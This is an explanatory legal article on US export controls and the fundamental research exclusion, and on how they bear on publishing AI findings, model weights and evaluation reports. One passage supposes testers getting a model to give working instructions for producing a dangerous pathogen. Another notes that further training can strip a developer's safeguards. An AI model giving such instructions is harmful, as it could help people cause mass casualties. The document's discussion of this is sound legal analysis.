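# The Fundamental Research Exclusion and Export Controls on Publishing AI Findings

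## What do export controls cover, and when is sharing research an export?

Export controls are laws that require government permission before certain goods, software or information go to another country or to a foreign person. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals. In the United States the controls cover technical knowledge as well as hardware, so ordinary science would be very hard to carry on without an exemption. The fundamental research exclusion exempts findings from export licensing if researchers intend to publish them and have accepted no restrictions on publication. The policy behind the exclusion dates from a 1985 presidential directive, National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189).

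Companies, universities and government institutes regularly publish findings about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and a few of those findings could help someone build a weapon or copy a leading model. If a treaty required such publication, a US developer would need to know whether complying with it could violate export law.

### The two regimes

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses, along with ordinary commercial goods and some less sensitive military items. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Weapons and other military items fall under the stricter International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls administers under the Arms Export Control Act.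 Other agencies run narrower programs. For example, the Energy Department controls technology for producing special nuclear materials, and the Treasury administers sanctions.

The two main regimes each have a list. Items on the ITAR's US Munitions List are generally under the State Department's jurisdiction alone, and BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes them. The EAR's list is the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a five-character code called an export control classification number (ECCN). For example, BIS created ECCN 4E091 in January 2025 for the weights of the largest AI models. The 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. Items under BIS's jurisdiction that aren't on the list are called EAR99.

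With a few exclusions, the EAR cover every item in the United States, every US-origin item anywhere in the world, and some foreign products that contain US components or come from US technology. Complying with another country's law does not excuse breaking BIS's rules. But an item that is "subject to the EAR" does not necessarily need a license. A furniture company, for example, can ordinarily ship an office chair to France without one, even though the chair is subject to the EAR. Whether an exporter needs a license depends on how the item is classified, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

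BIS defines a license as an authority it issues for an export or other regulated activity, normally after the exporter applies. A license exception is a standing permission in the regulations that an exporter who meets the conditions can use without applying. BIS can also impose a license requirement on one company without a public rule, by sending it what lawyers call an is-informed letter.

The penalties are large enough to make people cautious. Under the U.S. Code's *Penalties* section for the 2018 act, a willful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Arms export violations carry the same maximums. Congress raised those maximums to $1 million in 1985 and 20 years in 2010, according to Counsel Stack's annotated copy of the statute, *Control of arms exports and imports*.

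Civil penalties under the 2018 act do not depend on willfulness, so an honest mistake can still lead to a large fine. BIS's *Penalties* page gives the EAR maximum as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Under the State Department's 2025 adjustment in the Federal Register, the ITAR maximum is $1,271,078 or, again, twice the transaction value. Agencies normally raise these figures every year, but Vought (2026), in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, told them to keep the 2025 amounts because a government shutdown had left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the October inflation data used in the formula. BIS can also bar a violator from exporting, and other businesses may not then take part in an export transaction with that person.

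The "twice the value" clause produces the largest penalties. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252.5 million, the most the statute allowed, over transactions worth about $126 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026). Exporting information alone can also lead to a penalty. BAE Systems' US subsidiary agreed in August 2026 to pay $36 million to settle 104 charges under the arms export rules, over breaches it had reported itself. The charges included 38 unauthorized exports of technical data to China, according to Global Sanctions' *BAE Systems’ US subsidiary agrees $36 million ITAR settlement* (2026).

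### Information as a controlled item

An "item" under the EAR can be a commodity, software or technology. Research can count as technology, which BIS defines as information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. This information can take any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a table of settings, a spoken remark or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

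The definition excludes information that is not necessary for any of those activities, and apart from some rules on foreign boycotts, the EAR do not apply to that information. Many entries on the Commerce Control List control only "required" technology, which means the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. BIS gives the example of an imaginary product that is on the list only if it runs at 400 MHz or faster. If methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 MHz, and adding D and E takes the product past 400, only D and E are required technology, even though nobody could build the product without A, B and C.

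This matters for AI because much of the research is general. A paper on why neural networks generalize may be useful to everyone who builds one without being peculiarly responsible for any performance level on a control list. A detailed recipe for reaching a listed capability could meet that standard.

The ITAR counterpart is technical data. According to eCFR's *Technical data*, the government's online text of the rule, the term covers information required for activities such as designing, developing, producing, operating, testing or modifying defense articles. It also covers software directly related to those articles, classified information about them, and anything under an invention secrecy order. The definition excludes scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities, information in the public domain, and basic marketing descriptions.

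The terms "technology" in the EAR and "technical data" in the ITAR overlap a good deal. BIS's proposed rule, *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations*, explains that technology may or may not be subject to the EAR, while technical data is subject to the ITAR by definition. A published paper can therefore contain technology in the ordinary sense and still not be subject to the EAR. Under the ITAR, material in the public domain is not technical data.

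Software means one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. BIS separates source code, which programmers write and read, from object code, which a machine executes. This distinction affects what a company may show its own employees.

### A conversation in an office

Sending an item out of the United States in any manner, including by email, is an export. Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. Release can happen through an oral or written exchange, or through an inspection that actually reveals the technology or source code. The deemed export rule does not cover object code, so a company can generally let a foreign employee in the United States run a program even if it would need a license to show that employee the source code.

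Suppose an American engineer at a chip company in Texas explains an unpublished step in a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague on a work visa, who grew up as a Chinese citizen and is now a citizen of Canada only. Even though the conversation takes place in the United States, the company has exported technology to Canada, because BIS goes by the foreign person's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Most technology can go to Canada without a license, so the company probably didn't need one. If the colleague were still a Chinese citizen, the company might well have needed a license.

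Now suppose the conversation was about a missile guidance unit, and the information was technical data under the ITAR. The ITAR do not use the phrase "deemed export", but their definition of export, quoted on University of Nevada, Reno's *Deemed exports* page, includes oral or visual disclosure to a foreign person in the United States or abroad. The State Department also counts nationality more strictly. Boston College's *Key Definitions* explains that the release is an export to every country where the person has ever held citizenship or currently holds permanent residency. The conversation is therefore an export to China as well as Canada, and the State Department's policy is to refuse licenses for exports to China.

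A green card would end the problem under both regimes, because lawful permanent residents are not foreign persons. Neither are refugees and others with protected status. The EAR definition of a foreign person also includes foreign companies, foreign governments and international organizations. An AI developer that gave an unpublished test report to the New York office of a treaty body would be sharing it with a foreign person, and would have to check whether the report contained controlled technology.

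A company may store unclassified technology or software on a server abroad without this counting as an export, provided it uses end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and does not intentionally store the files in certain listed countries. But if the company shares a password knowing that this will lead to a release that requires a license, it needs the same authorization to share the password.

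### Export control and classification

People often confuse classification with export control because either can stop a scientist from sharing a result. Classification keeps information from anyone, American or not, who lacks either a clearance or a need to know. Export control governs who may receive information that usually isn't secret. The American engineer in Texas could have explained the manufacturing step to every US citizen in the building without exporting anything. If the step had been classified, telling an uncleared American colleague would have been an offense.

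Officials also classify particular pieces of information, generally ones that the government owns, produces or controls, whereas the holder of information has to work out its export status. A researcher at a private laboratory may have a controlled document that carries no marking, and the researcher or the employer has to compare it with the lists. BIS will classify an item or give an advisory opinion on request, but nobody may rely on either as a ruling that the item is subject to the EAR.

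Classification and export controls overlap in places. Classified information about defense articles is one kind of technical data, so sending it abroad raises questions under both systems. The EAR's exemption for published material applies only to unclassified technology and software, so printing a leaked secret in a newspaper does not make it exempt.

### What AI researchers produce

A current AI model is essentially a large file of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers, often many billions of them, until the model gives useful outputs. Anyone who has the trained weights, fairly standard software and enough computing power can run the model. They can also train it further, which can remove the developer's safeguards.

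An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests and get answers without receiving the weights. The difference matters for export control because a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model from a customer or a country, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already copied.

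Model weights don't fit neatly into the legal categories, because they are not a program in the usual sense and engineers can't read them as an explanation of anything. BIS treated them as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091. Other products of AI research are easier to classify. Code is software, and a paper is information that may or may not amount to technology. An evaluation report, which describes how testers probed a model and how it performed, can contain both information and code, and often includes the test questions.

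Transcripts, the word-for-word records of what testers typed and what the model answered, are harder to classify because they can be sensitive for reasons that have little to do with AI. If a tester got a model to give working instructions for producing a dangerous pathogen, the transcript might contain technology for a biological item on the control list. A summary score from the same test, such as "the model completed 7 of 10 steps," almost certainly would not contain that technology.

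Posting any of this on a public website makes it available in nearly every country at once. The University of Pittsburgh lists posting on the internet as an ordinary way of exporting, alongside email and the telephone. But with narrow exceptions, the EAR treats unclassified technology as "published", and no longer subject to the regulations, once it is available to the public with no restrictions on its further spread. An engineer may therefore need a license to send a finding to one colleague in Beijing but not to release it to everyone in the world. For AI findings, especially those a safety treaty might oblige a developer to release, the question is when publishing removes the need for a license.

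## Where did the policy of leaving fundamental research open come from, and does it still hold?

The exemption for published research came out of a Cold War dispute over how much the Soviet military was learning from American science. In the 1970s US officials began to worry less about the machines the Soviet Union could buy and more about the know-how behind them. In a 1976 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended focusing export controls on design and manufacturing knowledge. Once officials focused on controlling knowledge, scientific papers and lectures were an obvious next target.

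By 1982 senior officials wanted tighter controls on journal articles and even on face-to-face meetings between scientists, according to a National Academies report quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025). The best-known clash came that August at an optical engineering conference in San Diego. Shortly before it opened, the Defense Department warned that some unclassified papers might violate export law, and authors withdrew about 100 of them.

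### The Corson report

The National Academies published their report, *Scientific Communication and National Security*, a month later. The Defense Department helped sponsor it, along with the National Science Foundation (NSF), several scientific societies and some private foundations. Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, chaired the panel that wrote it.

President Reagan's directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), later summarized the panel's finding that a significant amount of US technology had reached the Soviet Union by many routes, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little.

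The panel wanted no restrictions on university research, basic or applied, unless a technology passed four tests at once:

- It was developing rapidly, with little time between a scientific result and its use.
- It had direct military applications, or it was a dual-use technology that involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
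- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

People often call this approach "high walls around narrow areas" because it protects a few things strictly and leaves the rest alone. The panel did allow for a small gray area of research that was sensitive but not worth classifying. Government contracts for that research could keep out researchers from certain countries and give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a paper. Reagan's directive has no such middle category.

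### NSDD-189, clause by clause

NSDD-189 is about a page long and begins by defining fundamental research as "basic and applied research in science and engineering" whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly within the scientific community. The directive distinguishes this from proprietary research and from industrial development, design, production and product use, whose results organizations ordinarily restrict for commercial or security reasons.

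Fundamental research includes applied research, so a finding can be useful and still qualify. The test is whether scientists usually publish results of that kind, regardless of how dangerous a particular result is. This makes the definition awkward for an AI company, where one team might publish its evaluation of a model but keep the training method secret.

The policy is that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted." Where national security requires control over information from federally funded research, agencies are to use classification. Each agency must decide whether classification is appropriate before awarding a grant or contract, and must periodically review its awards.

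Deciding in advance lets scientists know the terms before they start. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today, November 1985), Lewis Branscomb, then IBM's chief scientist, wrote that he expected many campuses to turn down classified projects. He thought this was fair because everyone understood how classification worked.

The directive's last sentence forbids restrictions on the conduct or reporting of unclassified, federally funded fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes." Branscomb called this exception a second and more subtle "out" for agencies. He pointed out that these statutes included the arms export law behind the ITAR and the Export Administration Act, which was then the basis of the EAR. The exception therefore covers the laws that had already worried scientists.

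Others were more alarmed. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a 1986 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, described a cover memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive. The memorandum emphasized that agencies could still use these statutes to control unclassified information, but did not mention preserving openness or using the power cautiously.

NSDD-189 therefore doesn't exempt anything from export control by itself, and the word "export" does not appear in it. The exemption is in the regulations. When Branscomb wrote, the Commerce Department was redrafting its rule on research, working mostly from language that an interagency task force had written in the spirit of the directive. The wording has survived well. Berkeley Lab, a federal research laboratory in California, sets the three definitions side by side on its export control page, and both the EAR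 and the ITAR still turn on whether people ordinarily publish and broadly share the results. (The next section covers the detailed tests.)

The regulations also reach further than the directive because the EAR definition has no funding condition. This matters for AI companies, which pay for most of their own research. Branscomb believed the policy covered open research in corporate laboratories, at least in principle, but the sentences in NSDD-189 on classification and restrictions refer only to federally funded research. A company that wants to publish a safety finding can therefore rely on the regulations but would struggle to rely on the directive.

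### What the exception means in practice

NSDD-189 is a presidential instruction to federal agencies. Another president can revoke it without Congress's approval, and Congress can override it by passing a law. Revoking it would remove the main policy reason for leaving the export rules as they are, but no one's export obligations would change until BIS and the State Department amended those rules.

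Congress has used its power several times. In 2001 COGR, an association of research universities, noted that nobody had revoked the directive, but that Congress had moved all satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's. The move included research satellites, their scientific instruments and the related data, so university space scientists had to work under the stricter arms rules.

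Another example is the Wolf Amendment of 2011, which prohibits NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China unless Congress authorizes it or the FBI certifies that it poses no national security risk. NASA counts a paper as bilateral collaboration if all its authors are affiliated with US or Chinese institutions, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Research Security for America's Future in Space* (2026). The prohibition applies even if the research is unclassified and anyone can read the paper for free.

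### Why later administrations kept it

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, scientists feared new restrictions on anything that terrorists might use. Condoleezza Rice, then the national security adviser, wrote that November that NSDD-189 would remain in effect. She argued that open and collaborative basic research was the key to US technological leadership. In those years the National Academies added an argument about defense, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that badly designed limits on access can also hold back the people who would put the information to good use. The same is true of AI safety research, because developers need to know about a weakness before they can fix it.

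Government contracting officers kept writing publication limits into unclassified research contracts. In May 2010 Ashton Carter, then the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told the department that classification was the only appropriate way to control fundamental research for security reasons. The Pentagon also sent its acquisition executives a memorandum on contracted research with a copy of NSDD-189 attached, according to *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*, a page from the Association of American Universities. These reminders suggest that officials did not always follow the directive on their own.

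By 2019 the concern was China, and the NSF asked JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the government, how to protect research from foreign influence. JASON recommended reaffirming NSDD-189 and advised against new categories of controlled but unclassified research, partly because clear boundaries within fundamental research are so hard to draw. It thought agencies should treat an undisclosed foreign tie as a breach of research integrity, like any other failure to disclose.

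President Trump took a similar approach in January 2021 with *NSPM-33*, a memorandum on protecting government-funded research from foreign interference. It uses NSDD-189's definition of fundamental research and credits openness with supporting American innovation. JASON reexamined the question in 2024 and reached the same conclusion about NSDD-189's principles.

In May 2025 the Congressional Research Service judged that the NSDD-189 framework had "largely persisted." Federal policy has become more open than it was in 1985 in one way, because agencies must now require that papers from research they fund, and the data behind them, be free to the public without delay.

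### Where the policy stands in 2026

The second Trump administration does not appear to have revoked NSDD-189, but the rules on whom federally funded researchers may work with have changed.

Much of the pressure came from the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report on research that the Pentagon had paid for. The committee found about 1,400 papers from a two-year period that involved collaboration with Chinese institutions, and over 700 of them had partners in China's defense research and industrial base, according to the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026). (In July 2026 the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, put the total at about 2,400, again with more than half tied to the defense base, in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*.)

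The Pentagon, now called the Department of War, responded in January 2026 with a memorandum from Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering. According to its announcement, *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*, the department will stop giving fundamental research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies, keep its risk reviews in one repository and develop automated vetting. Officials must also spot-check at least a quarter of ordinary fundamental research awards each year, and all of those that already carry security conditions, according to the American Institute of Physics newsletter *The Week of Jan 12, 2026* (2026). The announcement does not mention NSDD-189, and none of these steps limits what a researcher may publish.

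The Pentagon's list of restricted foreign institutions has more effect on everyday research. Starting in fiscal year 2026, the department cannot fund fundamental research at a university if the work involves collaborating with a listed institution or its employees, or using the institution's equipment. These terms are in the introduction to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286*, which doesn't mention NSDD-189 either.

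The list has 130 organizations in China, Russia and Iran, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). Many are military academies, but the list also includes Fudan University, Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Moscow State University and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. A US university could not use Pentagon money to test an AI model jointly with any of these organizations, but it could still publish its own test results, which all of them could read. In August 2026 the Pentagon told 30 US institutions to audit their ties to organizations on the list.

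Congress wrote the funding ban into the annual defense acts for 2025 and 2026, as AAU explains, so the ban is consistent with NSDD-189, which gives way to statutes. Later measures are harder to reconcile with the directive. In April 2026 the Pentagon extended the ban to every organization on any US government restricted-entity list, and Moolenaar promised to keep working to write the extension into law, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). In July the NSF announced it would do much the same, according to the committee's *Moolenaar* (2026).

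If these wider bans are agency policy with no statute behind them, they seem to conflict with the directive's last sentence, which protects both the conduct and the reporting of research. The agencies could reply that choosing whom to fund is different from restricting research, since scientists can still do the work with other money. That is a reasonable reading, but it doesn't help a laboratory that depends on federal grants. In practice, the new rules narrow the directive's protection for collaboration but not its protection for publication.

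The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (August 2026) continues in this direction, calling for protecting sensitive science "without unduly slowing the pace of innovation." The administration wants automated vetting of research proposals, continuous monitoring of funded projects and cybersecurity guidelines for researchers (Nextgov, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*, 2026). High-risk organizations would lose fundamental research funding, and agencies would try to reduce over-classification (Smith, *OSTP Issues National Security Science, Tech Strategy*, 2026). Willrich's *White House Releases National Security Science & Technology Strategy* (2026) describes the protection measures as closer scrutiny of foreign investments, companies and personnel.

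None of the measures in these accounts would require scientists to get permission to publish. But the White House also plans separate strategies for 14 technology areas, including AI. If the administration decides to restrict the publication of AI research, the AI strategy would be a natural place to announce it.

### Whether to revise the directive

NSDD-189 depends on a line between research that people share and development that they keep to themselves, and that line has blurred since 1985. Reagan's directive included a warning that a "more significant problem may well develop" as government, universities and industry worked together more closely. According to the Congressional Research Service, JASON's 2024 report listed several ways this had happened. Academic research is now closer to commercial products, and civilian technology contributes more to military strength. The internet has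 made research global. China also has a policy of military-civil fusion, under which civilian science is meant to serve the armed forces.

The House Select Committee on China adds that openness only works if both sides practice it. In the committee's view, Chinese universities and institutes serve a state plan to acquire foreign technology, while the Chinese government limits foreign access to the country's largest academic database. Contrary to a common objection, the committee also argues that restricting collaboration is useful even when the results will be public, because a paper contains only conclusions and selected methods. A collaborator also learns about the failed experiments, parameter tuning and laboratory techniques, which can save a rival a great deal of time and money.

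This is a good argument, and it probably applies to AI, where much of the skill in training a model never gets into a paper. But it supports limiting collaboration. If the published paper is the less valuable part of the research, there is less reason to stop anyone from publishing it.

Defenders of the directive doubt some of the evidence. COGR has reported concerns about the committee's method, which relies heavily on counting papers with American and Chinese co-authors. Co-authorship doesn't prove meaningful collaboration, and because papers take a long time to come out, an author's listed employer may not be their employer during the research. The committee replies that anyone who accepts credit as an author has taken part in the research to some degree. Neither argument shows how much useful knowledge China gained, which should be the basis for any decision to revise NSDD-189.

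The broader argument for the policy is that openness helps the United States more than secrecy would. Restrictions can slow discovery, which itself harms national security. They may also deter foreign scientists, and more than 20% of the US science and engineering workforce was born abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's report. The Federation of American Scientists argues that current policy is already shutting out talented people with global connections. The federation would shift the policy's focus from university faculty to risky technologies and ensure that private companies are well protected, since most sensitive technology comes from them.

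Defenders also point out that the government can still classify anything truly dangerous. Classification works well for research that an agency funds, because the agency can decide whether to classify the work before it begins. It works much less well when a company, using its own money and computers, finds that its AI model can help someone make a weapon. The government generally could not classify that finding unless the company was working under a government contract. To keep it from foreign readers, an administration would probably turn to export controls instead, and would then have to deal with the exemption for published research.

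## How do the rules decide whether a research finding is exempt?

A researcher who wants to know whether a finding is exempt from the EAR can work through four questions:

1. Is the information already public?
2. If it isn't, does it come from research whose results people ordinarily share?
3. Do the researchers intend to publish it?
4. Has anyone accepted limits on publishing it, or on who may take part in the research?

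A finding is usually exempt if the answer to the first question is yes. An unpublished finding is exempt if the answers to the second and third questions are yes and the answer to the fourth is no.

The rules are mostly in sections 734.7 and 734.8 of the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*. BIS wrote most of the current wording in June 2016. Its published replies to comments on the draft are often clearer than the rules.

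### Information that is already public

Section 734.7 treats unclassified technology or software as published when it has been made available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination." It can be released through a public website, a library, an open conference or a journal subscription. A publisher can charge for a paper as long as anyone can buy it, and BIS explained in 2016 that copyright does not count as a restriction. A report isn't published if a company gives it only to researchers it has approved or makes readers promise not to pass it on, even if thousands of people have read it.

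Publishing controlled information therefore normally ends the control, and the publisher doesn't need BIS's permission first. One commenter on the 2016 rule called internet posting a "loophole", since the website might be obscure and the rule sets no minimum time for keeping the page up. Another warned of intentional abuse. BIS kept the wording and confirmed that published technology is not subject to the EAR.

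The publisher may still be breaking another obligation. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* gives the example of a non-disclosure agreement. An official answer in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) covers a scientist whose Energy Department grant required clearance before publication. The EAR did not apply to the paper, but publishing it without clearance could lead to penalties under other laws.

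BIS also agreed with a commenter that its definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and said other laws cover those cases. This leaves unclear whether export controls still apply to leaked information.

Scientists have to show a paper to other people before it comes out, and many of those people are abroad. BIS therefore treats a manuscript, dataset, formula or algorithm as already published when a researcher sends it to co-authors, journal editors, reviewers, organizers of open conferences, or other researchers doing fundamental research. The recipients can be in any country, but the sender must intend the material to become public if the journal or conference accepts it.

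This list doesn't include foreign governments or companies that only want to see a draft early. An AI developer that sent a draft to a foreign safety institute for comment would have a stronger case for exemption if the institute's staff were co-authors or were doing fundamental research themselves.

### Research that people ordinarily share

Most findings stay unpublished for months while researchers check them and write them up. Section 734.8 covers this period by exempting technology and software that arise during, or result from, fundamental research, if the researchers intend to publish them.

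Research counts as fundamental if it is in science, engineering or mathematics and its results are ordinarily published and shared broadly within the research community. The researchers must also have accepted no restrictions on it to protect business secrets or national security.

BIS first proposed to copy the definition in NSDD-189, but also asked for comments on a shorter one that covered "non-proprietary" research. Twenty commenters objected to that term, mostly because they found it vague, and BIS replaced it with the words about accepted restrictions, which some of them had suggested. BIS also dropped the references to basic and applied research, because sorting research into those categories would not change the result.

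The definition isn't limited to any type of institution, so it covers companies as well as universities. Before 2016, the rules also covered companies, but in a separate paragraph on corporate research (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). It treated a company's work as fundamental research to the extent that its scientists were free to publish. BIS then merged the separate paragraphs into one test.

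Eleven commenters asked BIS to keep a sentence presuming that university research was fundamental. BIS declined, saying that the presumption still existed but had no effect on the legal status of any technology, which depends on whether the research meets the criteria. A professor and an AI company therefore face the same test, although the company will usually find it harder to pass because it keeps more of its work secret.

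"Ordinarily" is the hardest word in the definition to apply, because the rule doesn't specify whose publishing practices count or how narrowly to categorize the research. An AI company that publishes safety test results but not training methods could reasonably argue that it should compare its test results with other test results, not with everything its laboratory produces. The rule allows that reading but doesn't require it.

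### Intent to publish

According to BIS, the intention to publish takes research outside the EAR. BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs* explain that research intended for publication can qualify for the exclusion even if no journal ever accepts it.

The exemption also covers results that a team has not yet published, which matters most inside the laboratory. Suppose a team in California includes a doctoral student from China and is studying a process on the Commerce Control List. The professor's conversations with the student about each week's results are exempt because the results arise during fundamental research and the team plans to publish them. If only published work were exempt, the professor might need a license for those conversations.

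The exemption can end partway through a project. Once a researcher, university or company decides to keep a result secret, any technology in it becomes subject to the EAR. If a manager in the California laboratory decided to hold back one step of the process as a trade secret, the team would have to check whether it needed a license before discussing that step with the student again.

Results that researchers have agreed to restrict can qualify as fundamental research once the restrictions expire or someone removes them. A developer that has kept a finding secret for a year can therefore still release it, but sharing it with a foreign colleague during that year may have needed a license.

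### Accepted restrictions

Researchers count as intending to publish only to the extent that they are free to publish without restriction. Almost all research goes through some kind of review first, so section 734.8 lists three kinds that leave the exemption intact:

- A review solely to protect patent rights, if it delays publication only temporarily.
- A review by a sponsor solely to make sure that the paper does not accidentally reveal confidential information the sponsor supplied.
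- A review of work by scientists at a federal agency or a federally funded research center, under that institution's own system for releasing information.

The word "solely" limits the purpose of a sponsor's review. A sponsor can check that a paper doesn't contain its trade secrets, but if it can also block a conclusion it dislikes, the researchers have accepted a restriction. None of the three reviews is meant to catch dangerous content, so it is uncertain whether a company can withhold hazardous details without losing the exemption for them. A later section discusses this problem.

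A delay in publication doesn't by itself end the exemption. BIS's draft would have required researchers to be free to publish without restriction "or delay", but BIS removed those two words after a commenter pointed out that papers are very often late for reasons unrelated to their content.

If researchers voluntarily submit a paper for US government review, the work still counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls. If the government funded the research and imposed specific security controls, the results qualify only after the researchers have satisfied all those controls and are free to publish.

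BIS's examples of specific controls include a government right to refuse publication, and bans on showing early results to non-US citizens or letting them take part in the research. A general reminder in a contract that export laws exist, or that the government may classify the work, is not a specific control.

A contract that limits who may take part in the research can remove the exemption even if it leaves the researchers completely free to publish. The University of Tennessee at Chattanooga's *Export Exclusions* states that the exclusion does not apply if the university accepts any clause that forbids foreign persons from participating. Someone who signs such a clause to be cautious may therefore create a licensing problem.

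One commenter told BIS that the government was allowed to restrict research it funds only by classifying it, which is close to the policy in NSDD-189. BIS called this "incorrect" because the EAR gives it authority to control unclassified technology, such as government-funded research that fails the test in section 734.8. So a contract that conflicts with the spirit of NSDD-189 can still bring the research under export control.

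### Inputs and equipment

The exclusion covers the results of fundamental research, but not controlled technology or software that someone brings in to conduct the research.

Suppose a chip company lends a university confidential data about a controlled manufacturing process, and the university's researchers plan to publish a paper on why the chips fail. The paper can be exempt even though the company's data is not, and the university may need a license before it shows the data to a foreign student. The data would be exempt too if the company had provided it intending that it be published, because section 734.7 covers material sent to fundamental researchers with that intention.

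Outside testers of AI models can face the same split. If a developer gives them confidential details of its safeguards, their findings may be exempt even if those details count as controlled technology. A foreign member of the testing team could then read the final report but might need a license to see the confidential details.

The exclusion never covers equipment. Two commenters asked BIS to exempt physical goods that result from fundamental research, but BIS refused, saying that the policy behind the exclusion applies only to technology and software. A laboratory that invents a controlled sensor can publish the design but may still need a license to mail the sensor to a colleague in another country.

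The exclusion covers software as well as technology, so an AI researcher's code can qualify on the same terms as the paper it accompanies. BIS's draft of section 734.8 mentioned only technology, and 32 commenters objected. Some argued that scientists may write their findings in computer language as well as ordinary language. BIS agreed and added software throughout the section.

Section 734.3 has a few other exemptions that don't depend on this test. One covers whatever a professor releases by teaching a catalog course or its associated laboratory. BIS proposed limiting that exemption to general principles commonly taught in schools, but went back to the old wording after 27 commenters said the change could subject advanced courses to export controls. Others cover information in patents and information for standards-related activities. The standards exemption could be useful to companies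 agreeing on common methods for testing AI.

### When publication does not end control

Section 734.7 has two exceptions, both for things that a machine can use directly.

The first covers encryption software classified under ECCN 5D002 on the Commerce Control List. This software stays subject to the EAR even after someone publishes it, unless it is publicly available object code and the matching source code meets conditions in another section of the rules. A printed book containing the source code is not subject to the EAR, but the same code on a disk can be. Anyone with a scanner could convert the printed code to an electronic file, which is partly why encryption researchers went to court over these controls in the 1990s.

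The second exception covers software or technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver, that someone has posted online in a format ready for a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool. It does not cover an article explaining how a receiver works, or even a printed set of drawings, because neither is a machine-ready file posted online. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Published* shows amendments to the section in January 2020 and April 2024.

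These exceptions matter for AI because they show that BIS can keep control of published material by amending its own regulations, without classifying anything. Model weights resemble a gun file more than a research paper, since people run them rather than read them. BIS's 2025 rule on model weights did not control published weights, but a future administration could add a third exception to section 734.7, and the two existing ones would be obvious templates for the wording.

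A similar exception for written safety findings would be a much larger change. The current exceptions control only files that directly carry out a task and leave explanations unrestricted. A rule against publishing a description of a model's dangerous behavior would restrict what people may tell each other, and it would probably face a stronger constitutional challenge.

### The narrower ITAR rule

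If a finding concerns a weapon or another item on the US Munitions List, the ITAR apply and exemption is harder to get. Section 120.34 of the ITAR, *Public domain*, defines public domain information as information that is published and generally accessible through one of eight channels. This list is exhaustive, unlike BIS's list of ways to publish, which only gives examples.

The channels include bookstores, libraries, subscriptions and patents. The list is old enough to include second-class mailing privileges. An open conference counts only if it takes place in the United States. The internet isn't on the list. The channel closest to online posting is public release in any form, which requires approval from the relevant US government department or agency.

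The eighth channel, fundamental research, is open only to accredited institutions of higher learning in the United States, so neither an AI company nor a British university can use it for its own research. Even an American university loses it by accepting restrictions on publishing the results, or federal money with specific controls on access to them. The ITAR have no list of permitted reviews like the one in section 734.8.

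The EAR exempt results that researchers intend to publish, while the ITAR definition of "public domain" begins with information "which is published" and then lists fundamental research as one of the ways this can happen. The University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns that unpublished results may not be in the public domain unless the relevant agency has approved them for unlimited release. On that reading, the ITAR would give a professor much less freedom to discuss early results with a foreign student.

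### Does publishing under the ITAR need prior approval?

Lawyers also disagree about whether someone who holds unpublished technical data needs government approval before publishing it through any of the channels. The text mentions approval for only one of them, but the State Department has argued that publishing technical data is itself a release that requires authorization, whether in a book, at a conference or on a website.

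The State Department tried to write this into the rule in June 2015. *International Traffic in Arms* (2015) would have required approval from the department, the Pentagon's security review office, the relevant contracting authority or another authorized official before technical data could enter the public domain. Anyone who passed on data knowing that its original release was unauthorized would also have violated the ITAR. People who didn't know would have been protected unless the government told them.

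The department said that the approval requirement was "not new" and that the draft merely made it more explicit. Critics thought the requirement was circular. Export Law Blog called it a Catch-22, because information that anyone could look up would not be public until the government agreed it was. BIS received 30 comments opposing the provision, even though another agency had proposed it.

The draft would have helped researchers in other ways. It added public websites to the list of ways to publish, and it treated draft papers sent to reviewers and conference organizers as public. It also extended the fundamental research provision to work outside universities if the US government had paid for at least part of it.

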